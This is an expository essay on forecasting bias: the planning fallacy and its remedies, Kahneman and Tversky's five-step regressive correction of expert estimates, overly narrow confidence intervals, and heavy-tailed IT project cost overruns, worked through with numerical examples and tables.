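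Griffin and Buehler replied that their own account makes no prediction in many of the areas where the memory account seems to predict better. Roy and colleagues answered that neglect of the past cannot fully explain underestimation if the neglected memories are themselves wrong. They also accepted that underestimation almost certainly has several causes and that the two accounts can both be true.

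If the memory account is right, correcting people's memories should improve their predictions. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld tested this in three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (2008). In the first two, students learned how long they had actually taken on a similar task (counting paper in one, writing an essay in the other) before predicting the next one. In the third, people at places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long a task had taken others on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three.

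This result is important because accuracy improved, which had not happened when Buehler and colleagues asked students to recall their past. But it does not settle the dispute, because giving people a true figure just before they predict both corrects a faulty memory and draws their attention to the past. Someone who had been neglecting distributional information would also benefit, and the third experiment, which used other people's times, looks much like the outside view.

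Other findings count against the memory account, at least as a general explanation. *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* compared how long students in an introductory programming course said they had worked with measured times. The students overestimated in 79% of cases, usually by 45% or more, so predictions drawn from those memories would be too long. Morrissey (2019), in *The Planning Fallacy put into Context*, found that people underestimated their future completion times but not their past ones. They also made shorter predictions after a task they could control than after one they could not, but how much control they felt they had made no difference.

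### Working time and completion time

Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments measure different things. Working time is the time spent on the task itself, while completion time is all the time until the task is done, including interruptions, other commitments and procrastination. *Backward planning* notes that people are more prone to underestimate completion time. *Self-regulation of time*, a paper on students' time estimates, reports that researchers disagree on whether people generally overestimate or underestimate working time.

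The memory account mainly concerns working time, while the 1994 studies asked for completion times. The computer tutorial took about an hour, so underestimating the work could make a prediction at most about an hour too early. The control group's predictions were more than a day too early, an error too large to come from misremembering how long such work takes. The students misjudged when they would get around to doing the tutorial.

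Surgery offers an unusually clear comparison because the same surgeon can estimate both the operating time and the total time the patient will be in the room. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021), in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, asked nine surgeons at one institution for both estimates. Over 759 cases, the surgeons underestimated total room time by 17.3% but did not underestimate their own operating time. Experienced people can evidently be right about their own part of a job and still be too optimistic about when the whole job will end.

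### The wish to finish early

The bias seems to respond to incentives, although the explanations based on neglect and faulty memory don't involve what the forecaster wants. Brunnermeier's slides summarize experiments in which people misplanned more when rewarded for finishing quickly and less when rewarded for predicting accurately. For example, people expecting a tax refund were more optimistic than those who were not. A reward for accuracy might work just by making people think harder. The effect of a reward for speed is harder to explain without some wishful thinking, because it shortens predicted completion times more than actual ones.

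People may also give low estimates to impress whoever is asking. *The social implications of planning* describes an experiment with 85 participants, half of whom were led to believe they had failed to finish an earlier task on time. Everyone then predicted how long a second task would take, either aloud to a familiar experimenter or anonymously. Only the spoken predictions were too low, and they correlated more weakly with actual times than the anonymous ones did.

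Buehler and colleagues had considered this possibility in their second study. They told some students that the study was checking the accuracy of their predictions and told others only that it was about student activities, and the bias was the same in both groups. But the researchers knew who had made each prediction, and later telephoned students whose work was unfinished. The two results are therefore compatible, because anonymity might remove the wish to look efficient even if knowing that someone will check does not.

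### Remedies

Unpacking is one of several remedies meant to improve the plan itself. It means listing the parts of a task before estimating the whole. It comes from Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, according to which people give more weight to an event when its components are spelled out. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people who unpacked a task gave longer estimates and showed much less of the planning fallacy, according to Moher, whose University of Waterloo thesis tested the method further. In two experimental comparisons using an office task, estimates for the whole job averaged 13% and 26% too low, while estimates built up from the parts averaged 0% and 8% too low.

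These gains are inconsistent. *Backward planning* reviews studies in which similar methods failed, and reports that unpacking works less well when a task has few parts, has easy parts, or is far in the future. Making a detailed plan can even increase the bias. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned online workers to one of two surveys and found that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthens estimates only when people are uncertain about chance events, rather than about facts they could look up. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate.

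A remedy that simply lengthens predictions, such as unpacking, helps people who would otherwise underestimate the time a task takes. People tend to overestimate the time for tasks of a minute or two, so unpacking would probably make those forecasts worse.

Backward planning starts from the finished task and works back to the present. In the first experiment in *Backward planning*, 232 students imagined that it was two in the afternoon and that they had a dinner date at eight. They wrote their preparations into half-hour boxes, and one group began with the last step before eight o'clock. In all four experiments, people who planned backward predicted that they would finish later than people who planned forward or in any order they liked. The authors think that reversing the order interrupts the story in which everything goes well and makes obstacles easier to notice. Only the fourth experiment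 recorded when people actually finished. The backward planners' predictions were less biased there, but the evidence that they were more realistic, and not just more cautious, comes from that experiment alone.

Prompting people directly to think about obstacles has worked in some experiments and failed in others. People can easily imagine a problem and then decide that it will not happen to them. Taking an observer's perspective may help. According to a Colby College summary of a 2012 study by Buehler and others, people who pictured the task in the third person considered more possible setbacks and were less influenced by their wish to finish quickly. But real observers of the computer tutorial overestimated completion times by more than the actors underestimated them, so imagining an observer's view could also overcorrect.

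Another approach is to change the behavior instead of the forecast. In his article for the SPSP, Buehler recommends implementation intentions, which are commitments to do particular parts of a task at set times. A student who reserves Tuesday evening for the tutorial may finish it on Tuesday as she predicted, even if her judgment hasn't improved. This only works for the parts of a project that the forecaster controls.

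Of all these methods, feedback on actual durations has the best evidence of improving accuracy, but it may improve estimates of working time more than predictions of completion dates. The error in the surgeons' estimates of their operating time fell from 13.6 minutes to 10.9 during the study. In *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies* (2021), members of a research group who logged their weekly tasks for nine months also became slightly better at estimating the hours a task needed. The four who took part throughout completed 47% of their tasks in the planned week during the first three months, 59% during the next three and 51% during the last three.

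## The five-step correction of a best guess

### Matching a prediction to an impression

An editor reads the manuscript of a novel and says that only one in twenty recent books of its type impressed him more. If someone then asks how well it will sell, Kahneman and Tversky expect him to name a figure that would put it in the top 5% for sales. He would be following the matching rule, by which people choose the prediction that ranks as high among outcomes as the case ranks among their impressions. The editor would readily admit that book sales are hard to predict, but he would still give the same figure as if his impressions were a perfect guide to sales.

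The evidence for the rule comes mostly from the 1973 paper. In one experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave subjects descriptions of college freshmen, each consisting of five adjectives such as "intelligent" and "hard-working". One group judged how impressive each description was compared with those of other freshmen, and another predicted each student's class rank at the end of the year. Five adjectives are a poor guide to a year's grades, so the predictions should have stayed much closer to the middle than the judgments. But the predictions were spread almost as widely, with an average standard deviation of 24.0 percentile points against 25.7 for the judgments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version with paragraph-length reports gave much the same result.

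In another experiment, three groups predicted the grades of ten imaginary students, each from a single score. One group believed the score measured the grades themselves. Another believed it came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could do well or badly depending on sleep and mood. These two groups made equally extreme predictions. The third group, which believed the score measured sense of humor, made more moderate predictions, but they would have been right only if humor and grades correlated at about 0.70.

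Experienced judges also make predictions that are too extreme. Officers on an Israeli army selection board predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates for officer training. They knew that research had found a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.40 between their predictions and the outcomes. The best predictions have a spread equal to the correlation times the spread of the outcomes, so the officers' predictions should have varied less than half as much as the actual grades. But the distributions of predicted and actual grades were virtually identical, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

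Matching predictions to the evidence can produce larger errors than predicting the class average every time. If matched predictions have the same average and spread as the outcomes, their average squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the outcomes, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Predicting the class average gives an error equal to the variance, so matching is worse when ρ is below 0.5. Properly regressive predictions give an error of 1 − ρ² times the variance.

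| ρ | Matching | Class average every time | Regressive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

When ρ is below 0.5, a forecaster who matches would do better to ignore the case and predict the average. The army officers, for example, would have been more accurate if they had given every candidate the average grade, although those grades would have been useless for telling candidates apart.

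### The steps

Kahneman and Tversky designed their procedure to correct this error. The analyst takes the expert through five steps:

1. *Choose a reference class.* The expert needs a set of similar cases whose outcomes he knows or can estimate with reasonable confidence. This is easy for books and films and harder for a new kind of product. In the harder cases it may help to predict a different quantity. Development projects in different technologies have little in common in their costs, but one can compare the percentages by which they went over budget.
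2. *Assess the distribution of outcomes.* If there are no statistics, the analyst asks how many copies such books sell on average, and what proportion sell more than 15,000. Long-range forecasts need more construction. To predict England's share of the world market in personalized urban transport in the year 2000, the expert could take England's current share in various advanced technologies, adjust for the long-term trend in its trade, and then ask how transport would compare with the rest.
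3. *Make an intuitive estimate.* The expert now uses what he knows about the particular case, and does not try to correct himself.
4. *Assess predictability.* The expert or the analyst estimates ρ, the correlation between predictions of this kind and outcomes.
5. *Correct the estimate.* The analyst moves it toward the class average:

corrected estimate = average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − average)

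Suppose the editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books in its category sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

The analyst then explains the calculation, and the expert decides whether to adopt the new figure, keep his own or settle on something in between. This is a weak point in the procedure because, if mistaken intuitions are as persistent as visual illusions, the expert will be tempted to move most of the way back to his original figure.

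The formula is easy to apply backwards. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 restatement of the five steps. In their example, a studio executive expects a film to take in $95 million, similar films average $40 million, and the correlation is 0.6. The printed calculation starts from the executive's guess and moves 60% of the way to the average, which gives $62 million. The 1977 formula starts from the average and moves 60% of the way to the guess, which gives $73 million. The printed version can't be right in general, because it would replace a perfect forecast (ρ = 1) with the average and leave a forecast with no predictive value (ρ = 0) unchanged.

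Within one class, the correction never changes the order of the forecasts, so an editor who only wants to pick the best three novels from a pile gains nothing from it. In *Coherence and correspondence in the psychological analysis of numerical predictions*, Ganzach (2009) makes the related point that some forecasters need to rank cases correctly, while others need their errors to be small. The correction serves the second purpose, but it can also change rankings between classes. Suppose the editor expects a cookbook to sell 10,000 copies, cookbooks average 8,000, and ρ is again 0.6. The cookbook's corrected figure is 9,200, which now ranks it above the novel.

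### Estimating predictability

The last step depends on ρ. If the expert has kept records of past predictions and outcomes, the analyst can calculate it. Otherwise, someone has to estimate it. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that the analyst draw up a scale of quantities of known predictability, from stock prices at the bottom to temperature at the top, and ask the expert to place his own forecasts on it. A publisher might think he predicts sales better than sportscasters predict point spreads in football, but not as well as weather forecasters predict the temperature two days ahead.

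Kahneman and Tversky also suggest asking the publisher to consider pairs of novels he is about to bring out and estimate how often he would be right about which would sell more. If his estimate is a proportion p, then 2p − 1 is an index that runs from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect ordering. They say that in many situations it can serve as "a crude approximation" for ρ. The 0.6 in the book example comes from a publisher who believes he would order 80% of pairs correctly.

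One can check how crude the approximation is. If predictions and outcomes are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and are related along a straight line), the exact relation is

ρ = sin(π(2p − 1)/2)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.81 instead of 0.6, and the corrected estimate becomes about 10,470 copies. The shortcut is always too low between the two extremes, and the gap is widest when p is about 0.78, so the example in the 1977 report is close to the worst case.

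| Pairs ordered correctly | Shortcut | Exact ρ | Corrected sales, shortcut | Corrected sales, exact ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 5,600 | 6,470 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 7,200 | 8,700 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 8,800 | 10,470 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 10,400 | 11,610 |

Using the wrong multiplier increases the average squared error, again measured in variances of the outcome, by the square of the difference between that multiplier and the exact one. For a publisher who matches and actually orders 80% of pairs correctly, the error is 0.35 with the exact multiplier, 0.39 with the shortcut, and 0.38 with his uncorrected intuitive estimates. So under these assumptions, correcting his forecasts with the shortcut makes them slightly less accurate than leaving them alone. The same is true of any matching expert who orders more than about 79% of pairs correctly.

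However, experts probably overestimate how many pairs they would get right. Kahneman and Tversky warn that hindsight makes past outcomes look more predictable than they were, and that people tend to remember cases in which a strong first impression proved correct. Suppose the publisher says 80% and the truth is 70%. The shortcut converts his 80% into a correlation of 0.60, close to the true 0.59, because its error nearly cancels his overestimate. It therefore seems sensible to use the exact conversion when p comes from a count of past forecasts, and the shortcut, as a rough allowance for overestimation, when p comes from memory.

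### Skewed outcomes

The formula is easiest to defend when outcomes are scattered evenly around a straight line. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, point out that the corrected prediction is then both the mean and the median of the outcomes for all cases given that prediction. Book sales are too skewed to meet this condition.

A common remedy is to work with logarithms, so that a doubling of sales counts the same whether it is from 1,000 copies or from 10,000. Suppose the natural logarithm of sales follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and average sales are still 4,000. The median book then sells about 2,430 copies, and a book that sells 12,000 is in the top 5 or 6%, which is close to the editor's "one in twenty". The correction moves the logarithm of the guess toward the logarithm of the median, which amounts to

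corrected median = 2,430 × (12,000 ÷ 2,430)^ρ

The average is higher than this median because the remaining uncertainty about the book is also skewed. Multiplying the median by e^((1 − ρ²)/2) gives the average.

| | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scale | 8,800 | 10,470 |
| Logarithmic scale, median | 6,330 | 8,840 |
| Logarithmic scale, average | 8,720 | 10,510 |

Taking logarithms does not change which of two books sells more, so ordering 80% of pairs correctly still implies a ρ of 0.81. Normality is also a more believable assumption for the logarithms than for the raw sales figures.

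For this guess, the two scales give nearly the same average. The logarithmic scale also gives a median of 8,840 copies, meaning that half of such books will sell fewer. A publisher budgeting for a long list of books needs the average, but to judge whether this book will sell the 9,000 copies that cover its advance, he needs the median, which shows that it probably won't. The two averages differ more when the guess is more extreme. If the editor had guessed 40,000 copies and ρ were 0.6, the ordinary formula would give 25,600 and the logarithmic one about 18,000.

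### When all the planners are optimistic

The Israeli curriculum team is a harder case for the formula. Its members guessed about two years. Comparable teams that finished had taken seven to ten, and the midpoint, 8.5, will do for an average. Nobody knows how well such guesses predict outcomes, so take ρ to be 0.3. The corrected estimate is

8.5 + 0.3 × (2 − 8.5) ≈ 6.6 years

This estimate is much better than two years, though it applies only to teams that finish. It is still too optimistic, because it is shorter than the time taken by the fastest team Seymour Fox knew of, and he had ranked this team slightly below average.

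The formula goes wrong because it treats a guess of two years as evidence that this team is extraordinarily fast. More likely, everyone who plans a curriculum guesses about two years. The formula assumes that intuitive estimates are right on average across the class, and that the only fault is that they are too spread out. If the whole group is too optimistic, the correction removes only part of the error:

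remaining bias = ρ × original bias

Suppose planners' guesses are six years too low on average. After the correction, they will still be 1.8 years too low if ρ is 0.3, and 4.8 years too low if ρ is 0.8. The formula removes less of the planners' shared optimism when they are better at telling quick projects from slow ones. For the honors theses that Buehler and colleagues studied, where ρ was 0.77, the formula would raise the average prediction only from 33.9 days to 38.9, well short of the actual average of 55.5.

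The solution is ordinary regression with an intercept, which Ganzach gives as the general form of the best prediction from a single piece of evidence:

corrected estimate = a + b × guess

Here b is ρ times the spread of the outcomes divided by the spread of the guesses. The constant a is the average outcome minus b times the average guess. The 1977 formula is the special case in which guesses and outcomes have the same average and spread.

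Applying this to the curriculum team requires knowing what other teams had guessed. Suppose their guesses averaged 2.5 years with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their actual times had a standard deviation of 0.9. Then b is 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 0.54, and a is 8.5 − 0.54 × 2.5, or 7.15. A guess of two years becomes 7.15 + 0.54 × 2, or about 8.2 years. If two years was the average guess, the corrected estimate would be 8.5 years whatever the value of ρ.

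These figures for the other teams are invented, and real ones are often missing because people remember how long a project took more often than what its planners first estimated. Without real figures, the analyst can ask the expert for a rank instead of a number of years. Lovallo and Kahneman do this in their 2003 version of the third step, in which the expert predicts where the project will fall along the distribution of outcomes. "Slightly below average" might mean 8.7 years, which the formula would then move to 8.6. The answer is reasonable because the expert has compared the team with other teams, and the team's optimistic plan no longer enters the calculation. Predicting the percentage overrun also helps, since the average overrun already includes the optimism that planners share.

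This suggests that the five-step formula is less suited to the planning fallacy than their appearance in the same report implies. People make the matching error when they have some idea of the range of outcomes and place the case too far from the average. A planner who adds up the steps in his schedule may never have thought about that range, so his estimate needs more than regression toward the class average.

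Shared optimism also appears outside planning. In the 1973 experiment with the three kinds of score, the average predicted grade was 2.27 when the score measured grades and 2.46 when it measured humor. Kahneman and Tversky call this tendency to predict better performance from poorer evidence leniency, and say they had seen it in many studies of academic predictions. A uniform shift like this belongs in the intercept, and multiplying by ρ will not remove it.

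### Estimates that are already moderate

Kahneman and Tversky offer a check the analyst can use if an expert objects that he has already allowed for uncertainty and that any further correction would go too far. The analyst asks him what proportion of manuscripts would have impressed him more than this one, and what proportion of books sell more than the 12,000 copies he forecast. If both answers are about 5%, the expert has matched his prediction to his impression without allowing for uncertainty.

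This test is good, and it is needed because people do sometimes moderate their predictions. The subjects who predicted grades from sense of humor did so, though not enough. *Guessing means*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture notes, lists a finding that people also regress their predictions toward the mean when given useless data.

Ganzach reviews experiments in which people made many predictions in a row and learned the outcome after each one. When the display encouraged matching, for instance by showing the evidence as a bar graph, predictions started too extreme and became more moderate with practice, approaching the correct slope. In other conditions, predictions started too moderate. When outcomes ran from −26 to 26, the average of zero was so obvious that people seem to have started from it and adjusted too little. The five-step correction would make such predictions worse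 by moving them even closer to the average.

Combining several pieces of evidence can also lead people to be too cautious. Suppose two equally good, independent tests together fully determine an outcome, and a candidate scores one standard deviation above average on one and two above on the other. A model that Ganzach discusses implies that people will average the two scores and predict 1.5. The correct prediction is (1 + 2) ÷ √2, or about 2.1, because each test measures something the other does not. Ganzach presents this undershooting as a hypothesis that was then untested.

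So the expert's protest deserves the most respect when he has made many similar forecasts and quickly learned how they turned out. Even then, his protest may be valid for only one kind of forecast. In an experiment by Ganzach and David Krantz, people who had learned to make regressive predictions of grades did not do the same when predicting salaries.

The analyst can also avoid the dispute by taking the expert's answer about how many manuscripts impressed him more than this one, finding the sales figure with the same rank in the class, and applying the formula to that figure. This leaves out any caution the expert has already built into his own forecast, so the correction cannot count it twice. The method still relies on the expert's memory of how manuscripts impressed him, which may be no better than his memory of how often he was right.

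### Exceptional outcomes

The other objection is that the method will hardly ever predict a bestseller. Kahneman and Tversky concede this, but answer that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others, which is harmful in most situations.

Suppose an editor reads 1,000 manuscripts, and his impressions and their sales are jointly normal on some scale, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.6. If he predicts top-5% sales for the 50 manuscripts that impress him most, about 15 of them will reach that level. If he made regressive predictions, he would forecast top-5% sales for only about three manuscripts.

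The editor with 50 predicted bestsellers will have 15 successes, which can make him look like the better judge. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) compare a manager who weighs a noisy signal correctly, by Bayes' rule, with one who relies on intuitive heuristics. They conclude that accurately predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability, because forecasters who overreact to their evidence make more extreme predictions and so get more of the extremes right. They report that two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts are consistent with this. So one should judge a forecaster on all his predictions, including the predicted bestsellers that failed.

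Kahneman and Tversky explain in their 1982 article why regressive predictions also look bad in retrospect. The predictions are unbiased when books are grouped by forecast, but not when they are grouped by actual sales. Books forecast to sell 8,800 copies will sell 8,800 on average. But for books that actually sold 12,000, the forecasts would have averaged only 6,880, with ρ at 0.6 and the ordinary scale. Raising the high forecasts would fix this but would make them too high on average.

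Kahneman and Tversky think regression conflicts with other things people believe about prediction. People expect a good rule to be able to get every case right, which regressive predictions can't do because they vary less than outcomes. People also expect every systematic effect to have a cause. The 1973 paper describes flight instructors who praised trainees for well-executed maneuvers, noticed that the next attempt was usually worse, and concluded that praise does harm. Kahneman and Tversky put the problem to graduate students in psychology, none of whom suggested that an unusually good maneuver tends to be followed by a worse one with or without praise.

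The protest is still partly right. A publisher may make most of his money from a few bestsellers, and an investor from a few companies, so the best guess is not the most useful number for them. In the logarithmic example with ρ at 0.6, the book that impressed the editor has about a 21% chance of selling more than 12,000 copies, compared with 5 or 6% for a typical book in the class. A publisher can bid high for it because of that chance, while accepting that it will probably sell far fewer.

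## The correction of intervals that are too narrow

A publisher who bids high for a novel because it might become a bestseller is relying on the range of possible sales as well as the best guess. Kahneman and Tversky think the range is often more useful than the best guess for making a decision. To get a 98% confidence interval, the analyst asks the expert for a low value that the outcome has a 1% chance of falling below and a high value that it has a 1% chance of exceeding.

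A single outcome can't show that an interval was too narrow, because 2% of outcomes will fall outside even a perfect judge's 98% intervals. The analyst therefore has to count these outcomes, called surprises, over many questions. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed a large number of such counts in 1977 and found that the surprise rate was typically above 25%. Kahneman and Tversky invite readers to check this by asking a few friends for intervals on figures from an almanac, such as the populations of countries.

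If errors follow a bell curve around the best guess, a 98% interval should extend 2.33 standard deviations on each side. An interval that misses 25% of outcomes extends only 1.15, so people were giving intervals about half as wide as they needed to be.

The less people know about a quantity, the more their intervals seem to fall short of the proper width. When Kahneman and Tversky asked for the air distance between New Delhi and Peking, 28% of the intervals missed the true value, compared with 15% for London to Tel Aviv, which is about as far. Their respondents knew less about the Asian route and gave wider intervals for it, but not wide enough. By the same bell-curve calculation, the intervals were about 46% of the proper width for the first route and 62% for the second. Two questions are not much evidence, though later work has found the same pattern.

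Weather forecasters are an exception. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied their intervals for the next day's temperature and found almost exactly the right proportion of surprises. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition and feedback. A forecaster encounters the same pattern of indicators many times, sees the next day what followed, and so learns how often each outcome follows that pattern. Few experts who forecast projects get this kind of practice.

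### Why people set them too narrow

Kahneman and Tversky name four causes of overly narrow intervals. The first is that people are not sensitive enough to the quality of their evidence. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an urn of red and white balls, two-thirds of them one color. One person draws four red balls and one white, and another draws 12 red and eight white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, for the small sample and 2⁴, or 16 to 1, for the large one. Most people thought the small sample was stronger evidence because a larger share of it was red.

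This cause does not always produce overconfidence. Someone who is about as confident with bad evidence as with good will be too confident when the evidence is bad, but may be too cautious when it is good. In the urn problems, for example, people's odds were far less extreme than the correct ones.

People also trust consistent evidence too much. Kahneman and Tversky asked subjects to predict students' class standing from their freshman grades. The subjects made essentially the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but were much more confident when they had only the B. Kahneman and Tversky suspect that the public would likewise trust three experts who all agree more than a panel of twelve in which ten agree. If each expert is independently right 60% of the time, the unanimous three give odds of about 3.4 to 1, and the divided twelve give about 26 to 1. (Experts who rely on the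 same sources are not independent, which would reduce the larger panel's advantage.)

The third cause is that experts assume normal conditions without saying so. An expert who forecasts a firm's revenue may leave out war, depression and sabotage, and say afterwards that the forecast didn't apply under those conditions. Suppose his 98% interval is right under normal conditions, but there is a 10% chance of abnormal ones, in which the outcome always falls outside it. His surprise rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or about 12%.

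The last cause is anchoring. People usually settle on a best guess before they think about extremes, and their estimates of the extremes end up too close to it.

Telling people about the problem does little good. Howard Raiffa and Marc Alpert urged their subjects to "spread those extreme fractiles!" (a fractile is a value with a stated chance of the outcome falling below it), but the bias remained. Kahneman and Tversky argue that this is because the instruction does not specify how far to spread them, and because the change required is too large to feel right. An expert who thought there was only a 2% chance of an outcome outside his interval must now believe the chance is around 30%. Trying to do this may leave him with no intuition about the problem.

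### Calculating the width

Kahneman and Tversky's more radical remedy is to stop asking for the interval and calculate it. The publisher first estimates the 90% interval for textbooks of the same kind, then narrows it according to predictability (ρ):

width for the case = width for the class × √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose that 90% of textbooks in the class sell within a range 20,000 copies wide.

| ρ | Width as a share of the class interval | Width for this book |
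|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% | 18,300 copies |
| 0.6 | 80% | 16,000 copies |
| 0.8 | 60% | 12,000 copies |
| 0.9 | 44% | 8,700 copies |

Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found it hard to believe that a correlation of 0.4 narrows the interval by only 8%. A forecast with correlation ρ leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in outcomes unexplained. The interval's width is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of that unexplained variance. At ρ = 0.4, 84% of the variance remains, and the square root of 0.84 is about 0.92, so the interval keeps 92% of its width. Halving the interval requires a correlation of about 0.87.

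A poor estimate of ρ therefore has little effect when ρ is low. For any ρ between 0 and 0.4, the interval's width is within about 8% of the class interval's, and the publisher could use the class interval instead. Errors matter more when ρ is high, since raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the width by more than a quarter.

The formula can also be used in reverse to check an interval the expert has already given. An expert whose interval is half as wide as the one for the class is implicitly claiming a ρ of 0.87. Under the exact relation between ρ and the ordering of pairs, he is claiming that he can pick the better seller of two books five times out of six. If he admits he can't, he is probably overconfident. Kahneman and Tversky give milder advice for such cases, which is to settle on an interval between his own and the one for the class.

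The formula assumes normal distributions, so for book sales it is better applied to logarithms, as with the best guess. For the novel whose corrected median was 6,330 copies, ρ was 0.6 and the standard deviation of the logarithm of sales in the class was 1. The 90% interval for the class runs from about 470 to 12,600 copies, a 27-fold range. The interval for this novel runs from about 1,700 to 23,600, a 14-fold range. It is narrower as a ratio but wider in copies, because uncertainty about the number of copies sold grows with expected sales.

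### Projects with extreme overruns

Taking logarithms is not enough for some kinds of project. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, divided actual by estimated cost for 4,677 IT projects from private firms and American government agencies. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the average was 1.8 and the standard deviation 8.5. A normal curve with that average and standard deviation has a 98% interval from −18 to 22 times the estimate, though costs cannot be negative. The worst project had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, a ratio of about 280.

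Small projects like that one don't fully explain the tails, since the group found similar tails for small, medium and large projects. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) had also found no cost overrun in the typical project among 1,355 public-sector projects, whose actual spending averaged $130 million.

Above a ratio of 2, the 2022 data fit a power law, a curve in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. There were 495 such projects, or 10.6% of the total. (The paper gives 26.5%, which, as Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023), in *Author's clarification*, explain, is their share of the 1,870 projects that overran.) The fitted curve implies

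share of projects above x = 10.6% × (x ÷ 2)^(−1.3)

The table shows the rarer overruns an analyst would calculate from an assumed curve, given only the median and the ratio that 5% of projects exceed. The figures are multiples of the estimated cost.

| Chance of exceeding the limit | Normal curve | Normal curve on logarithms | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 6.0 | 12.3 |
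| 0.1% | 5.8 | 10.9 | 72 |

If the power law is right, 2.6% of projects will exceed the limit that only one in 1,000 should exceed under the normal curve. Fitting the normal curve to logarithms instead reduces this to 1.2%, which is still twelve times too many. The error matters most to anyone who needs a budget that is very unlikely to be exceeded.

A heavy tail also undermines ρ, because a correlation only makes sense if the variance is finite, and under this power law it is not. One can still calculate a correlation from a sample, but a few projects will dominate it. Judging by the published figures, the two worst projects account for about 40% of the total squared deviation among all 4,677. Whether forecasts appear to predict overruns in this sample therefore depends largely on whether somebody happened to expect trouble with those two.

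It is safer to take the interval's limits directly from past projects and not narrow them. This requires a large class of projects, because small classes seldom include the worst cases. Under the fitted curve, if one class has ten times as many projects as another, its largest overrun will be about six times as large on average.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues go too far when they say that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist. Their best fit for the tail has a finite average. The average becomes infinite only when they fit the curve to projects above a cutoff between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached shared data, and their sample also leaves out canceled projects. They think both omissions make the record of IT projects look better than it is.

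Delays are less extreme than cost overruns. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the fitted tail was thin enough for the variance to be finite, so ρ is meaningful for durations, but the normal curve still describes the longest delays poorly.

### Later research on overprecision

Psychologists now use the term "overprecision" for the tendency to give intervals that are too narrow. Haran's dissertation describes it as the most robust kind of overconfidence and the hardest to correct, and reports that 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time. By the bell-curve calculation, such intervals are about 41% as wide as they should be, which is consistent with the size of the error in the 1977 report.

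The explanation for overly narrow intervals has needed revision. The difference between the two air routes is an example of the hard-easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, favor regression toward the mean as the simplest explanation. Confidence follows accuracy imperfectly, so it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. The researchers found the same pattern in 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 that had to guess a person's age at death. On average, the models estimated a 34% chance that their guess was within a year of the right age, but the actual rate was under 10%. They tended to be underconfident on easier versions of the question. This explanation is close to Kahneman and Tversky's point about the quality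 of evidence, but it means that overconfidence depends on how hard the question is.

Random error in setting widths also produces surprises. Suppose half of a forecaster's 98% intervals are half as wide as they should be and the rest are twice as wide. The narrow ones miss about 24% of the time and the wide ones almost never, so his overall surprise rate is about 12%. That is six times the intended 2%, but only half the rate in the 1977 review.

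*Wide of the Mark* casts doubt on the idea that people underestimate all uncertainty. It tested beliefs about chance events with known probabilities, and people's distributions were too wide. Perhaps people can imagine a wide spread of outcomes but overrate their own knowledge. This would fit a study by Albert Mannes and Don Moore, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*. The study traced overprecision at least partly to people being too sure of their own accuracy.

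The philosopher Kevin Dorst has a different worry, that these studies give people little reason to report honest intervals. If the experimenter pays for being right 90% of the time, the best strategy on ten questions is to give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one that is certainly wrong. A scoring rule that Winkler published in 1972 deals with this by penalizing a forecaster both for the width of each interval and for how far outside it the truth falls. For a 90% interval, the penalty for each unit outside is 20 times the penalty for a unit of width. The forecaster's best strategy is then to give the range he believes in.

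Changing the question helps more than urging people to widen their intervals. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the full range of possible outcomes into intervals and had people judge how likely each one was. This significantly reduced overprecision in three experiments, perhaps because people had to consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

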